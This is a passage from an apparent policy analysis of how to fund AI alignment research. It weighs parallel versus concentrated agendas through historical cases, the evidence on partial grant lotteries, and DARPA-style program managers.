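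The government also paid for the expensive stage in parallel, contrary to the lesson of Nelson's example. It funded factories and large-scale production while the vaccines were still in trials, knowing that some doses might be useless. This made sense because delay would mean more deaths. About 449,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by early February 2021. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, which would have been impossible if they had waited for authorization to start production.

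Good tests made it possible to compare the candidates. The late-stage trials had 30,000 to 50,000 participants each, and Perna says all the companies agreed to measure the same outcomes and share data.

The portfolio was less diverse than it looks, though. GAO explains that all six vaccines train the immune system to recognize the virus's spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, all six would probably have failed. The program was also only partly responsible for Pfizer's vaccine. Moncef Slaoui, its chief adviser, told BioCentury that Pfizer had carried all of its own financial risk, and that Warp Speed's main contribution was the incentive to take that risk.

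### The Human Brain Project

The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in October 2013. It was to run for ten years and cost €1.19 billion, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). Its founder, Henry Markram, said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of individual cells within a decade. Many scientists thought this far-fetched from the beginning, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

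In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the project's research in cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behavior, and 18 laboratories left. On July 7, 154 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter attacking the project's direction and management. More than 800 scientists eventually signed it.

A presentation by the Human Brain Project (2015) says its board opened a mediation process that October. All but two of the 27 scientists on the mediation committee sided with the critics on almost every point, according to an earlier article in Scientific American. In its March 2015 report, the committee criticized the concentration of power in a few leading scientists and told the directors to break the simulation into smaller parts, as Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project*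 (2015) reported. The committee also wanted cognitive neuroscience back in the core program. The board had already voted in February to replace the executive committee with a larger group. Yet the same presentation mentions a positive review by the Commission after the project's first year, so two groups of experts reached very different conclusions about the same project.

The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole brain. It had received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. Its scientists had mapped about 200 brain regions in detail, started a trial of personalized brain models for epilepsy surgery, and built EBRAINS, an online platform of data and tools for brain research.

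An expert panel then evaluated the project for the Commission and was enthusiastic. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, credit it with more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies, and with exceeding 9 of its 15 performance targets. Many of those targets counted the institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it. The project succeeded at what the panel describes as its specific objective, developing a digital infrastructure, but failed to meet the standard Markram set in public.

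The case is weaker evidence against concentration than it first appears. One contested vision won the money, but the work was fragmented. Six technical platforms began largely independently, and in 2023 a board member said that the neurorobotics group still had no link to the more clinical one. David Hansel, a neuroscientist outside the project, complained that it never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. The leaders did drop one approach, cognitive neuroscience, but they did so because they had a different view of the project's purpose, not because an experiment had shown that it was failing.

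### Fusion and the cost of commitment

Fusion researchers have had good reason to concentrate on one design, the tokamak, which confines hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. By 2006, tokamaks had come closer than any other magnetic design to producing as much power as it takes to heat the plasma. That year, the EU and six countries signed the agreement to build ITER, a giant tokamak in France. ITER is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power that goes into the plasma. That goal is easy to test in principle, but the test requires the whole machine. The partners originally expected to switch it on in 2016, and the schedule that ITER's management proposed in 2024 has experiments with full fusion fuel starting in 2039. As the members have built more of the machine, dropping the design has become harder.

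It is less clear that ITER crowded out other designs. Tokamaks were dominant long before the 2006 agreement. In 1986 the United States finished a large machine in California that used a different magnetic design, then closed it without running an experiment. Other designs survived after the agreement. Germany finished the Wendelstein 7-X, a stellarator that confines plasma with twisted magnets, and switched it on in 2015. In December 2022 an American laser facility got more energy from a fuel capsule than its lasers had delivered to it. The United States did cancel a stellarator in 2008, but after large cost overruns. ITER probably took some money from its rivals, although without ITER governments might have spent that money outside fusion.

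The German stellarator and the American lasers survived because someone had a separate reason to pay for them. Germany had its own research program, and the lasers belonged to the US nuclear weapons program. A pooled alignment program should therefore consider how much of the world's alignment funding it absorbs. If every government puts its whole alignment budget into the pool, nobody may be left to fund the agendas the pool rejects.

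### How much four cases can prove

These cases are famous partly because of how they turned out. Fewer historians would study a parallel program in which every approach failed, or a program that quietly succeeded with one approach. The cases also differ in much more than the number of approaches. Groves and the vaccine developers had enormous budgets, an urgent deadline and a clear goal, any of which might explain their success.

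Systematic evidence is scarce. Scherer knows of none on how widely organizations use parallel research, though he suspects that the well-known examples are typical. DuPont, for instance, made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon and took five further. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) studied actual projects to work out when a manager should start or continue parallel work. According to Lenfle, the subject then disappeared from project management research. A proper test would compare the success rates of many single-path and parallel programs with similar goals and budgets, but no such comparison seems to exist.

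The cases are better evidence of how parallel programs work than of how often they succeed. The centrifuge and the protein vaccines show that early favorites can lose, and the plutonium gun shows that a backup can become essential. Although the sample is biased, these examples still show what can happen to a program that commits early.

### What happens without a final test

Unlike a bomb or a vaccine, an alignment method for future systems can be tested only in part before anyone relies on it, because success on current models may not carry over to those systems.

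This weakens the case for spreading the effort. In the earlier example with three independent agendas, dividing 12 teams 6-4-2 gave a 48.5% chance that at least one agenda would work, compared with 38.0% for putting all 12 on the best one. That advantage assumes developers can tell which agenda worked. If they can't, and must rely on one method, their best choice is the 0.4 agenda, which has only a 31.1% chance of working with six teams, so concentrating would have been better. Spreading is better only if testing has at least a 40% chance of identifying a working method. Developers who could use several methods in the same system would depend less on such a test, but many of the leading techniques are hard to combine.

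The Manhattan Project had a small version of this problem. The laboratory had based the design of its main bomb on plutonium made in an accelerator, which was a poor guide to plutonium made in a reactor. It discovered the mistake because it could measure reactor plutonium more than a year before it needed a bomb. Alignment researchers may not get a comparable measurement until the system they are worried about has been built.

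## When is a lottery better than a ranking?

After a program has set an agenda's budget, it still has to choose which projects to fund, and reviewers' scores are a poor guide to which projects near the cutoff will do better. A partial lottery chooses among those projects at random. In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council became the first major funder to use one. The Swiss National Science Foundation, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy have since tried them too.

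### Why funders draw lots

Supporters say lotteries save effort, reduce bias, stop applicants from over-preparing, protect unusual ideas and let a funder test its own judgment. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

A draw saves a panel from debating proposals near the funding line, but the saving is modest because reviewers still have to read every proposal and applicants do most of the work before that debate. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, surveyed participants in Freiraum, a German scheme for innovation in higher education. A full proposal took the applicant 39 hours on average and collaborators another 33, while a reviewer spent less than two hours assessing it.

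Freiraum saves much more by holding its lottery first. In 2024, applicants submitted 6,033 short outlines, the foundation drew 500 of them, and reviewers chose 152 of the resulting full proposals. Luebber and colleagues estimate that this used €4.19 million of people's time, 68% less than if applicants had written full proposals from the start. The comparison relies on applicants' own guesses about whether they would have written full proposals. An alignment program should hesitate to copy this design, because the draw eliminated more than 90% of the outlines before any expert judged them, and a similar draw could eliminate the only serious proposal on a neglected question.

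A draw at the end can't remove bias from the screening that comes before it. In 2023, the UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) began drawing lots among proposals rated just below its top tier. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) compares four rounds under the new scheme with four earlier ones. White applicants' lead in award rate over applicants of other ethnicities fell from about 16 percentage points to about 9. The change was not statistically significant, and some of it was luck, since a typical draw would have left the gap at about 12. Even a draw among all fundable proposals would not have narrowed the gap much. The Alignment Project rejected most applicants at the first stage, so a lottery among its finalists would have left most of any bias in place.

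The argument about over-preparation comes from economics. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat grant applications as a contest in which each researcher chooses how strong a proposal to write. The researcher's payoff is

(*v* + *v*₀) η(*x*) − (1 − *k*) *c*(*v*, *x*)

Here *v* is the project's scientific value, *v*₀ is any private reward for winning, such as a promotion, and η(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins. Writing the proposal takes effort *c*, measured in research the applicant could have done instead. The applicant recovers a share *k* of *c* because writing sharpens ideas.

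When a funder ranks proposals and makes fewer awards, researchers have to write stronger proposals to win, which uses up more of the value of the research. In a lottery, they compete only for a place in the draw, which is worth less when there are few awards, so they spend less time on it. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the value lost per funded project in a lottery depends on the share of applicants who qualify for the draw, not on the number of awards.

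The table applies the paper's illustrative assumptions to a funder that can support 15% of applicants. The assumptions are that the best project is worth 1 and the worst 0.25, applicants recoup a third of their effort, and reviewers judge perfectly.

| | Ranking | Draw among the best 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a funded project | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Value lost to writing, per funded project | 0.63 | 0.38 |
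| Net gain | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Net gain if winning also brings a private reward of 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.09 |

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a lottery funds weaker projects but wastes so much less of researchers' time that science comes out ahead. The model's numbers do not come from data, and real reviewers make mistakes, which reduces the waste because polishing a proposal achieves less when reviewers can't tell good from very good. The result could also reverse if a few projects were worth many times more than the rest and reviewers could recognize them. But the concern about wasted time is plausible for alignment, where experienced researchers are scarce. Shortening applications may not help. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them.

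Lotteries might also help unusual ideas, which reviewers tend to mark down. The Austrian Science Fund has used one since 2019 in 1000 Ideas, a scheme for risky research. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation comparing the scheme with the fund's conventional grants. Applicants' past citations mattered less for winning, and signs of novelty in their publications mattered more. Citations to the resulting work also varied more, as expected of riskier projects, and about a quarter of the winners said they had failed to meet their original aims. However, the scheme also hides applicants' names and asks for risky ideas, so the lottery may not explain all of these differences. A lottery also can't help an unusual idea that fails the screening before the draw.

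### Three rules for the draw

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, compare three ways of deciding which proposals enter the draw and with what chance. Each proposal gets an interval covering its plausible range of quality, for example from its lowest review score to its highest. The funder can say which of two proposals is better only if one interval lies entirely above the other. In this example, a funder has five proposals and can fund two.

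| Proposal | Interval | Point estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7–9 | 8 |
| B | 5–8 | 6.5 |
| C | 4–7.5 | 6 |
| D | 3–6.8 | 5 |
| E | 1–2 | 1.5 |

The most common method is to randomize above a threshold. The funder rejects every proposal whose interval lies entirely below some minimum and gives the others equal chances. With a threshold of 3, only E drops out, and A, B, C and D each have a 50% chance of being funded. This method funds D and rejects A one time in three, even though A's lowest plausible score is higher than D's highest.

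The Swiss National Science Foundation ranks proposals, then draws a funding line at the point estimate of the last one the ranking would fund, which here is B's 6.5. Proposals whose intervals are entirely above the line are funded, those whose intervals are entirely below it are rejected, and the rest enter a draw for the remaining places. A is therefore funded, E is rejected, and B, C and D each have a one in three chance of the remaining place.

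The third method, MERIT, is Goldberg and colleagues' own. It considers every true ranking that the intervals allow and counts how many of the best *k* proposals the funder would support on average under each, where *k* is the number of places. It then chooses each proposal's probability of funding, *pᵢ*, to make the lowest of those averages as high as possible:

maximize over *p* the minimum over σ of ∑*pᵢ* · 1[σ(*i*) ≤ *k*], where ∑*pᵢ* = *k*

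Here σ(*i*) is proposal *i*'s place in a possible true ranking, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. MERIT also guarantees that the funder never supports a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better.

In the example, the two best proposals could be A and B, A and C, A and D, or B and C. D can't be in the top two without A, because A is certainly better than D. MERIT has several equally good solutions here. The one that treats B and C alike is to fund A and toss a coin between B and C. The table shows how many of the true best two each method would fund on average.

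| True best two | Ranking (funds A and B) | Threshold of 3 | Swiss rule | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| A and D | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The Swiss rule has the lowest worst case because it guarantees A a place and gives D the same chance as B or C. But an ordinary ranking guarantees as much as MERIT here, so five proposals are too few to show MERIT's advantage, which matters more when many intervals overlap. In tests with data from the Swiss foundation and two machine learning conferences, MERIT's worst case was better than the Swiss rule's by up to 19% of the available places. When Goldberg and colleagues simulated reviews that followed the Swiss foundation's statistical model, the two methods did about equally well.

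The choice of intervals can matter more than the choice of rule. With the foundation's own intervals for 353 proposals from 2020, the Swiss rule sends about 13 to the draw. With intervals that cover any score a missing review might have given, it sends about 95.

These rules can also give odd results. If D's highest plausible score fell from 6.8 to 6.4, the Swiss rule would cut its chance from one in three to zero. In the 2020 data, increasing the number of awards from 89 to 90 lowered some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%. Under MERIT, too, a larger budget can lower a proposal's chances. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule can always achieve the best worst-case result and also ensure that an extra award never lowers any proposal's chances.

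The same researchers later proposed a simpler method, the Clipped Linear Lottery, in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026). They found that under existing designs, changing one review by one point could shift a proposal's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. Under their lottery, the chance rises in a straight line with the score until it reaches 100%. If each point added about 33 percentage points, A would be certain to win, and B, C and D would have chances of about 56%, 39% and 6%. They suggest MERIT for funders that distrust the numerical scale, and the linear lottery for those that mainly want to limit the effect of any single review.

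An alignment program would have reason to distrust the scale, because mathematicians and machine learning engineers may mean different things by a score of 7. But MERIT is harder to explain to applicants. It also assumes that every project costs the same, so a program with grants of different sizes would have to group proposals by size first.

### Why a confident funder gains nothing from chance

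Goldberg and colleagues also prove that a funder with a complete probability model can't increase the expected value of its choices by randomizing. Given the reviews, such a funder can calculate the expected value of every possible list of winners and choose a list with the highest. The expected value of a lottery between lists is a weighted average of their expected values, so it can't exceed the highest. If project X has a 60% chance of being better than project Y, choosing X is right 60% of the time and tossing a coin is right 50% of the time. If the chances are equal, tossing a coin is right as often as choosing either project.

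This is awkward for the Swiss foundation, which uses a probability model to calculate its intervals and then draws lots. If the model is right, some fixed list would do at least as well as the lottery.

Worst-case reasoning changes the answer because it assigns no probabilities. If the funder can't say how likely X is to be better, either fixed choice could be wrong, but a coin flip has a 50% chance of picking the better project, whichever that is. Similarly, if a funder has 60 places for 120 proposals it can't tell apart, any fixed list of 60 might contain none of the best 60. A random draw will include 30 of them on average, though a single draw can still go badly.

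Whether a funder should plan for the worst case depends on how far it trusts its probabilities. Goldberg and colleagues argue that funders rarely have the data to check a model of their reviewers, which is certainly true in alignment. But the worst case is the one an opponent would choose after seeing the funder's rule, and no opponent chooses the true quality of research proposals. A funder who would bet at even odds on X and Y has no reason to prefer tossing a coin to picking either one.

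The proof also takes the proposals and reviews as given and doesn't cover a lottery's effects on how long people spend applying, who applies, or what the funder learns for its next round. Even a funder that trusts its model might use a lottery because of those effects.

### Who applies and who wins

The British Academy's trial shows that a lottery can change the pool of applicants. Since 2022, the academy's fellows have screened applications for its small research grants for quality, and a draw has chosen the winners from those that pass. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to over 1,100, and that about 60% passed the threshold each time. In the 2025–26 round, the academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications. If 60% passed again, about one in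 three qualified applicants won.

Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications and received 11% of awards before the change, compared with 19% and 17% afterwards. Their share of awards was slightly below their share of applications in both periods, so most of the change in who won came from a change in who applied. Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) suggest the draw may have helped too. Non-white researchers' share of applications rose from 25% to 35%, while their share of awards rose from 19% to 34%.

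Other things could have changed in those years, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, 2025) used two of the academy's fellowship schemes as a comparison. They still found about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

The mix of winners also changed at the Volkswagen Foundation, which gave up to €120,000 each to 183 risky projects between 2013 and 2021 and added a lottery in 2017. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that women led one in six successful projects before the lottery and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applications. The lottery particularly helped early-career researchers, more of whom are women.

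More applicants also mean more work. With 70% more applications, each would have to take about 40% less time to write to keep applicants' total effort the same. The academy's assessors have more to read as well, although the trial was meant partly to reduce their workload.

### Testing the program's own judgment

A lottery may be most valuable as an experiment. When chance decides between qualified applicants, the winners and losers should be similar on average, so later differences show what the money achieved. If a funder also supports some projects its reviewers would have rejected, it can find out whether the reviewers were right.

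HERC, a health economics research center at the University of Oxford, describes the first randomized study of how medical research funding affects researchers' output. It followed 88 applicants who had passed review at New Zealand's Health Research Council and then entered a lottery for funding. After an average of 3.8 years, winners had published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (plausible range 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The study was therefore too small to show whether funding raised output by a third, lowered it by a third or had no effect. It also couldn't show whether a ranking would have picked better projects, because all the applicants went through the same lottery.

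The Volkswagen Foundation tested its reviewers against a lottery. In each round from 2017, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals, and the foundation then drew the same number at random from all eligible proposals. About 60% of projects in each group led to publications, and the groups did not differ in patent applications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), an account of a talk by the program's director, adds that the effects on careers and later funding were similar.

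This could mean that the jury had no useful ability to pick the best eligible proposals, but the test was weak. The foundation funded only 183 projects, some before the lottery began, so neither group can have had many more than 90. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points. The test also measured only whether a project published anything, so it couldn't show whether the jury was better at finding the rare project that mattered a great deal.

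Some trials have measured research results, but none has shown that a lottery leads to better or worse research than a ranking. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because its grants last up to two years and it needs more time to see what they produced. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how to fund science, ran its own trials and simulations and concludes in *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) that the evidence is too weak to call partial randomization highly effective.

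An alignment program could run a better test by setting aside some money for projects drawn from all proposals that pass a basic check for competence and safety, including those its reviewers ranked low. Some years later, experts who didn't know the original scores would judge the results. This would avoid the range restriction that affects the NIH studies.

The number of projects the test needs depends on how well reviewers' scores predict results. If the correlation is 0.4, roughly the corrected estimate for the NIH, about 47 projects would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it is 0.2, the test would need about 194. At the Alignment Project's average grant of about £450,000, 47 projects would cost £21 million of its £27 million, so a fund of that size could afford only pilot grants for the test. At £50,000 each, 47 projects would cost about £2.4 million and 194 would cost about £9.7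 million. Much of that money would still pay for useful research. The program would lose only the difference in quality between these projects and the ones the reviewers preferred, which the test would measure.

### Objections

Some people object that a funder should be able to give reasons for its decisions. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* considers it a valid concern that lotteries could damage public trust and frustrate researchers who expect merit to decide. A draw is at least easy to audit. The Swiss foundation has drawn papers from a glass jar in public, and the Volkswagen Foundation's legal adviser supervised its draw from a drum. Losing may also be easier to explain. The British Academy's chief executive says unsuccessful applicants like being able to tell their universities that they passed the quality test. The program would still have to defend its screening,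 which eliminates most applicants.

People who have taken part in funding lotteries are divided about them. In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram (2025) studied a small trial at the University of Leeds, in which six of 26 applications went into a draw for one award. Applicants, reviewers and moderators saw modest gains in efficiency and modest reductions in bias, but some worried that the method was unfair, blunt or a threat to quality. Applicants to Freiraum were split almost evenly between preferring its lottery and preferring conventional review, but only about a quarter thought the lottery would lead to better projects. Responses to the Volkswagen Foundation's survey were much more favorable, with 92% saying that partial lotteries promote equal opportunity, but the foundation surveyed only people who had won.

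Lotteries could also attract weak applications, because anyone who passes the screening has the same chance as the strongest candidate. There is little sign of this so far. The British Academy's pass rate held at about 60% while applications rose, although its assessors may have become more lenient. Reviewers for Freiraum found the proposals about as good as they had expected. A program should still limit how many proposals each team can enter, since submitting the same idea several times would raise a team's chance of winning.

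Coe's *Metascience comes of age* makes a more basic criticism. Two proposals whose scores differ by 0.2 of a mark presumably differ in some way, and if 0.2 is too small to count, it isn't obvious why one mark or ten should. A funder can answer this by estimating how much scores vary between reviewers and treating smaller differences as noise. A linear lottery also avoids choosing a single cutoff, because the higher-scoring proposal always has a slightly better chance.

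Funders have mostly used lotteries for small grants. British Academy awards are worth up to £10,000, and those in Austria's 1000 Ideas are worth between €50,000 and €175,000. NERC is an exception because it uses a draw in the scheme that replaced its standard grants. Vingre sees a case for drawing lots among equally ranked proposals in some conventional schemes too, but not all. The Alignment Project's average grant is more than twice the largest award in 1000 Ideas, so results from small grants may not fully apply to it.

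### Where chance fits

A lottery is most useful for choosing between similar projects within one agenda. A program usually can't give two teams half a grant each and expect both to finish, so it has to pick one. If reviewers can't tell which is better, a draw is quick and fair. The program should fund the clearly better proposals first, as under the Swiss rule and MERIT.

Each agenda should have its own draw. In a single draw for all qualified proposals, each agenda's share of the money would depend on how many qualified proposals it had. If 300 of 500 were about iterative alignment, that agenda would win about 60% of the awards, even though it already employs more people than any other.

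A program has little reason to use a lottery to set those shares, because it can divide its budget between agendas. In the earlier example with 12 teams and three independent agendas, an equal split gave a 47.1% chance that at least one agenda would work. Assigning all 12 teams to one agenda drawn at random would lower that chance to 28.5% on average. Even a program with no idea which agenda is best should therefore split the money rather than draw lots.

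Lotteries are also a poor fit for very large awards. Saving review effort matters in Freiraum, where grants are worth up to €400,000 and conventional review would have taken time worth about 26% of the budget. For a €100 million laboratory, 1,000 hours of expert review at €100 an hour would cost 0.1% of the award. A program that makes only one or two awards of that size also can't learn much from randomizing them, and one unlucky draw could cost it most of its budget.

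## Should single program managers decide?

Lotteries suit funders who can't tell which of two proposals is better. Funders can instead hire an expert they trust to know as a program manager, and let that person choose. The best-known example is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the Department of Defense created in 1958. By 2018 its roughly 100 program managers oversaw about $3 billion of research a year. Issues in Science and Technology's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* lists American agencies modeled on DARPA for intelligence, energy, health and infrastructure, as well as ARIA in Britain and SPRIN-D in Germany.

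### What a program manager does

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model works at DARPA and at ARPA-E, its counterpart for energy. Both agencies hire scientists and engineers from universities, companies and government for three to five years. The agencies can ignore the usual civil service rules, so they hire quickly and pay more. One DARPA office told prospective applicants that "everyone who has decision authority has an expiration date" (DARPA, 2024). Managers who can't build a career at the agency have less reason to protect their record with safe choices.

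A new manager must first design a program, which at ARPA-E can take 18 months of a 36-month contract. The manager, whom ARPA-E calls a program director, talks to researchers and companies, looks for a promising area that others have neglected, and sets a technical target. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E wanted ways to store electricity at a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, far below what was then possible. A typical program might divide $30 million among ten teams.

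Managers then choose the teams. At DARPA they can do this without outside review. ARPA-E collects reviews, partly because clean energy is more politically exposed than defense, but its directors can overrule them. Managers at both agencies also introduce researchers to one another and help assemble teams. Once work begins, they see each team's results every quarter and can change its goals, budget and deadlines, or stop the project.

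Program managers answer to superiors. In *The DARPA Model*, a former manager recalls that office directors coached managers before they pitched their programs, and that the head of the agency made the final decision. At ARPA-E, only the agency's head can legally award money and decides how much each program gets. The evidence on these agencies therefore mostly concerns how well one person chooses projects within a program, and is of little help in judging whether one person should divide a budget between interpretability and learning theory.

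### What happened when directors overruled reviewers

ARPA-E is useful to researchers because it collects review scores but does not require its directors to follow them. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) obtained the scores of 1,216 full proposals to 33 programs between 2009 and 2015. Each proposal had about three reviews, and ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals. Goldstein and Kearney also followed 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, for which the agency had paid $393 million.

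For each program, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals would have won if ARPA-E had funded the same number strictly by average score. They call the funded projects that would have lost "promoted", and these made up 55% of the 165 projects. Ranking by each proposal's lowest score instead gives 52%, and ranking by its highest gives 47%. Directors did give the scores some weight, since choosing without regard to them would have made about 69% of projects promoted. An extra point of average score, on a scale from 1 to 5, raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under strict ranking.

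Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to pick those on which reviewers disagreed. When Goldstein and Kearney analyzed the highest and lowest scores together, each extra point in the highest score raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while the lowest score made no detectable difference. The effect of the highest score shrank to about 6 percentage points, and became statistically weak, once they also included the median score. Directors therefore seem to have agreed with the typical reviewer most of the time and given some extra weight to an enthusiastic one.

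Directors also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative", even over others with the same average score, although only 2% of reviews used the word. Reviewers' scores for technical merit and impact predicted directors' choices, but their scores for the team's qualifications and management plan hardly did.

The promoted projects did about as well as the others. The table shows the share of all 165 projects that reached each result, and how much more or less often promoted projects reached it after adjusting for program, award size and organization type. "Market engagement" includes private investment, new companies and commercial products. The plausible range is about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

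| Result | All projects | Difference for promoted projects | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 points | −14 to +20 |
| Any of these | 75% | +4.2 points | −10 to +18 |
| All of these | 8% | −1.6 points | −17 to +13 |

These ranges are wide enough to include a large advantage or a large disadvantage. Projects that won despite a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, which suggests that detractors may have been partly right. With 15 comparisons, though, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

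Even a precise finding of no difference would have two possible explanations. Directors may have recognized good projects that the reviewers undervalued, or the scores may have had so little to do with results that any competent project would have done as well. In the second case, drawing lots would have matched the directors' choices at less expense. Distinguishing between these explanations would require following the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected, and Goldstein and Kearney had no data on what became of them. They also stress that papers, patents and investment are only early signs. ARPA-E exists to transform the energy system, which takes decades, and knowing whether each project published anything isn't enough to tell whether directors found more of the rare projects that might do it.

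### Steering, stopping and handing over

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that in the agency's first years, directors went against the ranking for 49% of projects, and that this share ranged from about 30% to 91% between programs. Project selection therefore depends a lot on who the director is. Some directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they mixed safe and risky projects, while others wanted mostly risky ones.

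At ARPA-E, active management usually meant revising projects rather than ending them. The agency stopped only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. At least 45% had a milestone added or removed, and the average project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its schedule by half a year. Directors rate each project green, yellow or red every quarter, and red means the project has missed a major milestone and may not recover. About a third of red projects had a better rating one quarter later, so stopping projects at their first red rating would have ended some that could recover. A pooled program should not count on early stopping to free much money if its managers behave like ARPA-E's.

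About 70% of ARPA-E projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies found no sign that these projects were more likely to end early or miss their goals. ARPA-E projects last two or three years and have written milestones, and technical contractors stay on to help the next director. But an alignment agenda that needs ten years would have three or four managers in succession, any of whom might want to change its direction.

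The National Academies' committee concluded that empowered directors were important to ARPA-E but did not guarantee success. Goldstein and Kearney did the quantitative analysis for the committee as consultants and wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* with two of its members, so the committee's conclusion is not independent support for their findings. The best evidence for the model therefore comes largely from one group of researchers who studied one agency's first six years.

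The National Academies also mention a hiring study that is evidence against giving managers discretion. Managers could overrule a job test, and the people they hired despite lower scores left sooner than those who had scored higher. Hiring differs from choosing research, but the study shows that experienced people can make results worse by overriding a crude score.

### DARPA's famous successes

DARPA's reputation rests on technologies it helped create, including the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft. DARPA promoted some of these in a report it commissioned for its 50th anniversary. A list of successes can't show how often the model works, because it leaves out the programs that achieved nothing. A better method is to trace every program the agency began in a particular year. The Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001) includes such a study of programs that began in fiscal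 year 1991, though DARPA paid for the work.

Outsiders have had little chance to check whether DARPA's program managers choose good projects. As far as Azoulay and colleagues knew in 2018, DARPA had opened its archives to only two academics, the historians Roland and Shiman. One quantitative study, by Colatat (2015), found that scientists at MIT were more likely to form new collaborations with DARPA's money than with other agencies' money. This supports the idea that managers connect people, but it doesn't show that they pick good projects. Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy have used data from 2012 to 2019 to study whether DARPA's managers choose well because of private information or favor people they know, but they have not yet released their working paper.

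DARPA's defenders argue that one success as large as the internet justifies many failures. That may be true of an agency that has run programs for more than sixty years, but it's less reassuring for a small one. Suppose one program in a hundred is transformative. An agency that runs 30 programs then has a 74% chance of producing no transformative program, and an alignment effort with six managers running one program each has a 94% chance. A pooled alignment program would need its managers to succeed much more often than that, and DARPA's list of successes gives no reason to expect that they would.

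### Which agendas suit the model

Azoulay and colleagues think the model works only under certain conditions. The field needs a mission with measurable goals. The technology should exist already but be largely unexplored, so that a modest effort could improve it greatly. And something should be stopping private companies from developing it themselves, such as high costs or an uncertain market.

Alignment meets the second condition fairly well, and probably the third, since a company that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone. Measurable goals are harder to set. Azoulay and colleagues give a US initiative to revolutionize understanding of the human brain as an example of a bad fit, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. "Understand what a neural network computes" has the same problem. A manager could make the goal measurable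 by asking teams to find aims deliberately planted in a network, but the teams might not get any better at finding real ones.

Program managers are better suited to formal verification, where a proof is either valid or not, than to learning theory, where researchers often can't say in advance which result they need. For work like that, it may be better to fund good people and leave them alone. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study of biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had funded without fixing their research plans in advance. These biologists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists with NIH grants for predefined projects.

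Azoulay and colleagues also suspect, though nobody has tested it, that the parts of the model depend on one another. Someone who picks risky projects needs the power to change or stop them later, and talented people may not take the job without that power. If so, a program that lets managers choose projects but requires a committee to approve every change of plan would take on the risk without being able to control it.

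### What critics say

In *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA*, Paschkewitz and Patt (2023), both former DARPA program managers, object to the spread of agencies modeled on DARPA. They argue that the main thing the United States lacks is diffusion, in which companies take up new technologies and adapt them to many uses. They point to the early smartphone app business and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, where progress sped up because many people could quickly build on a breakthrough. Another agency that produces breakthroughs won't help much if few organizations adopt them.

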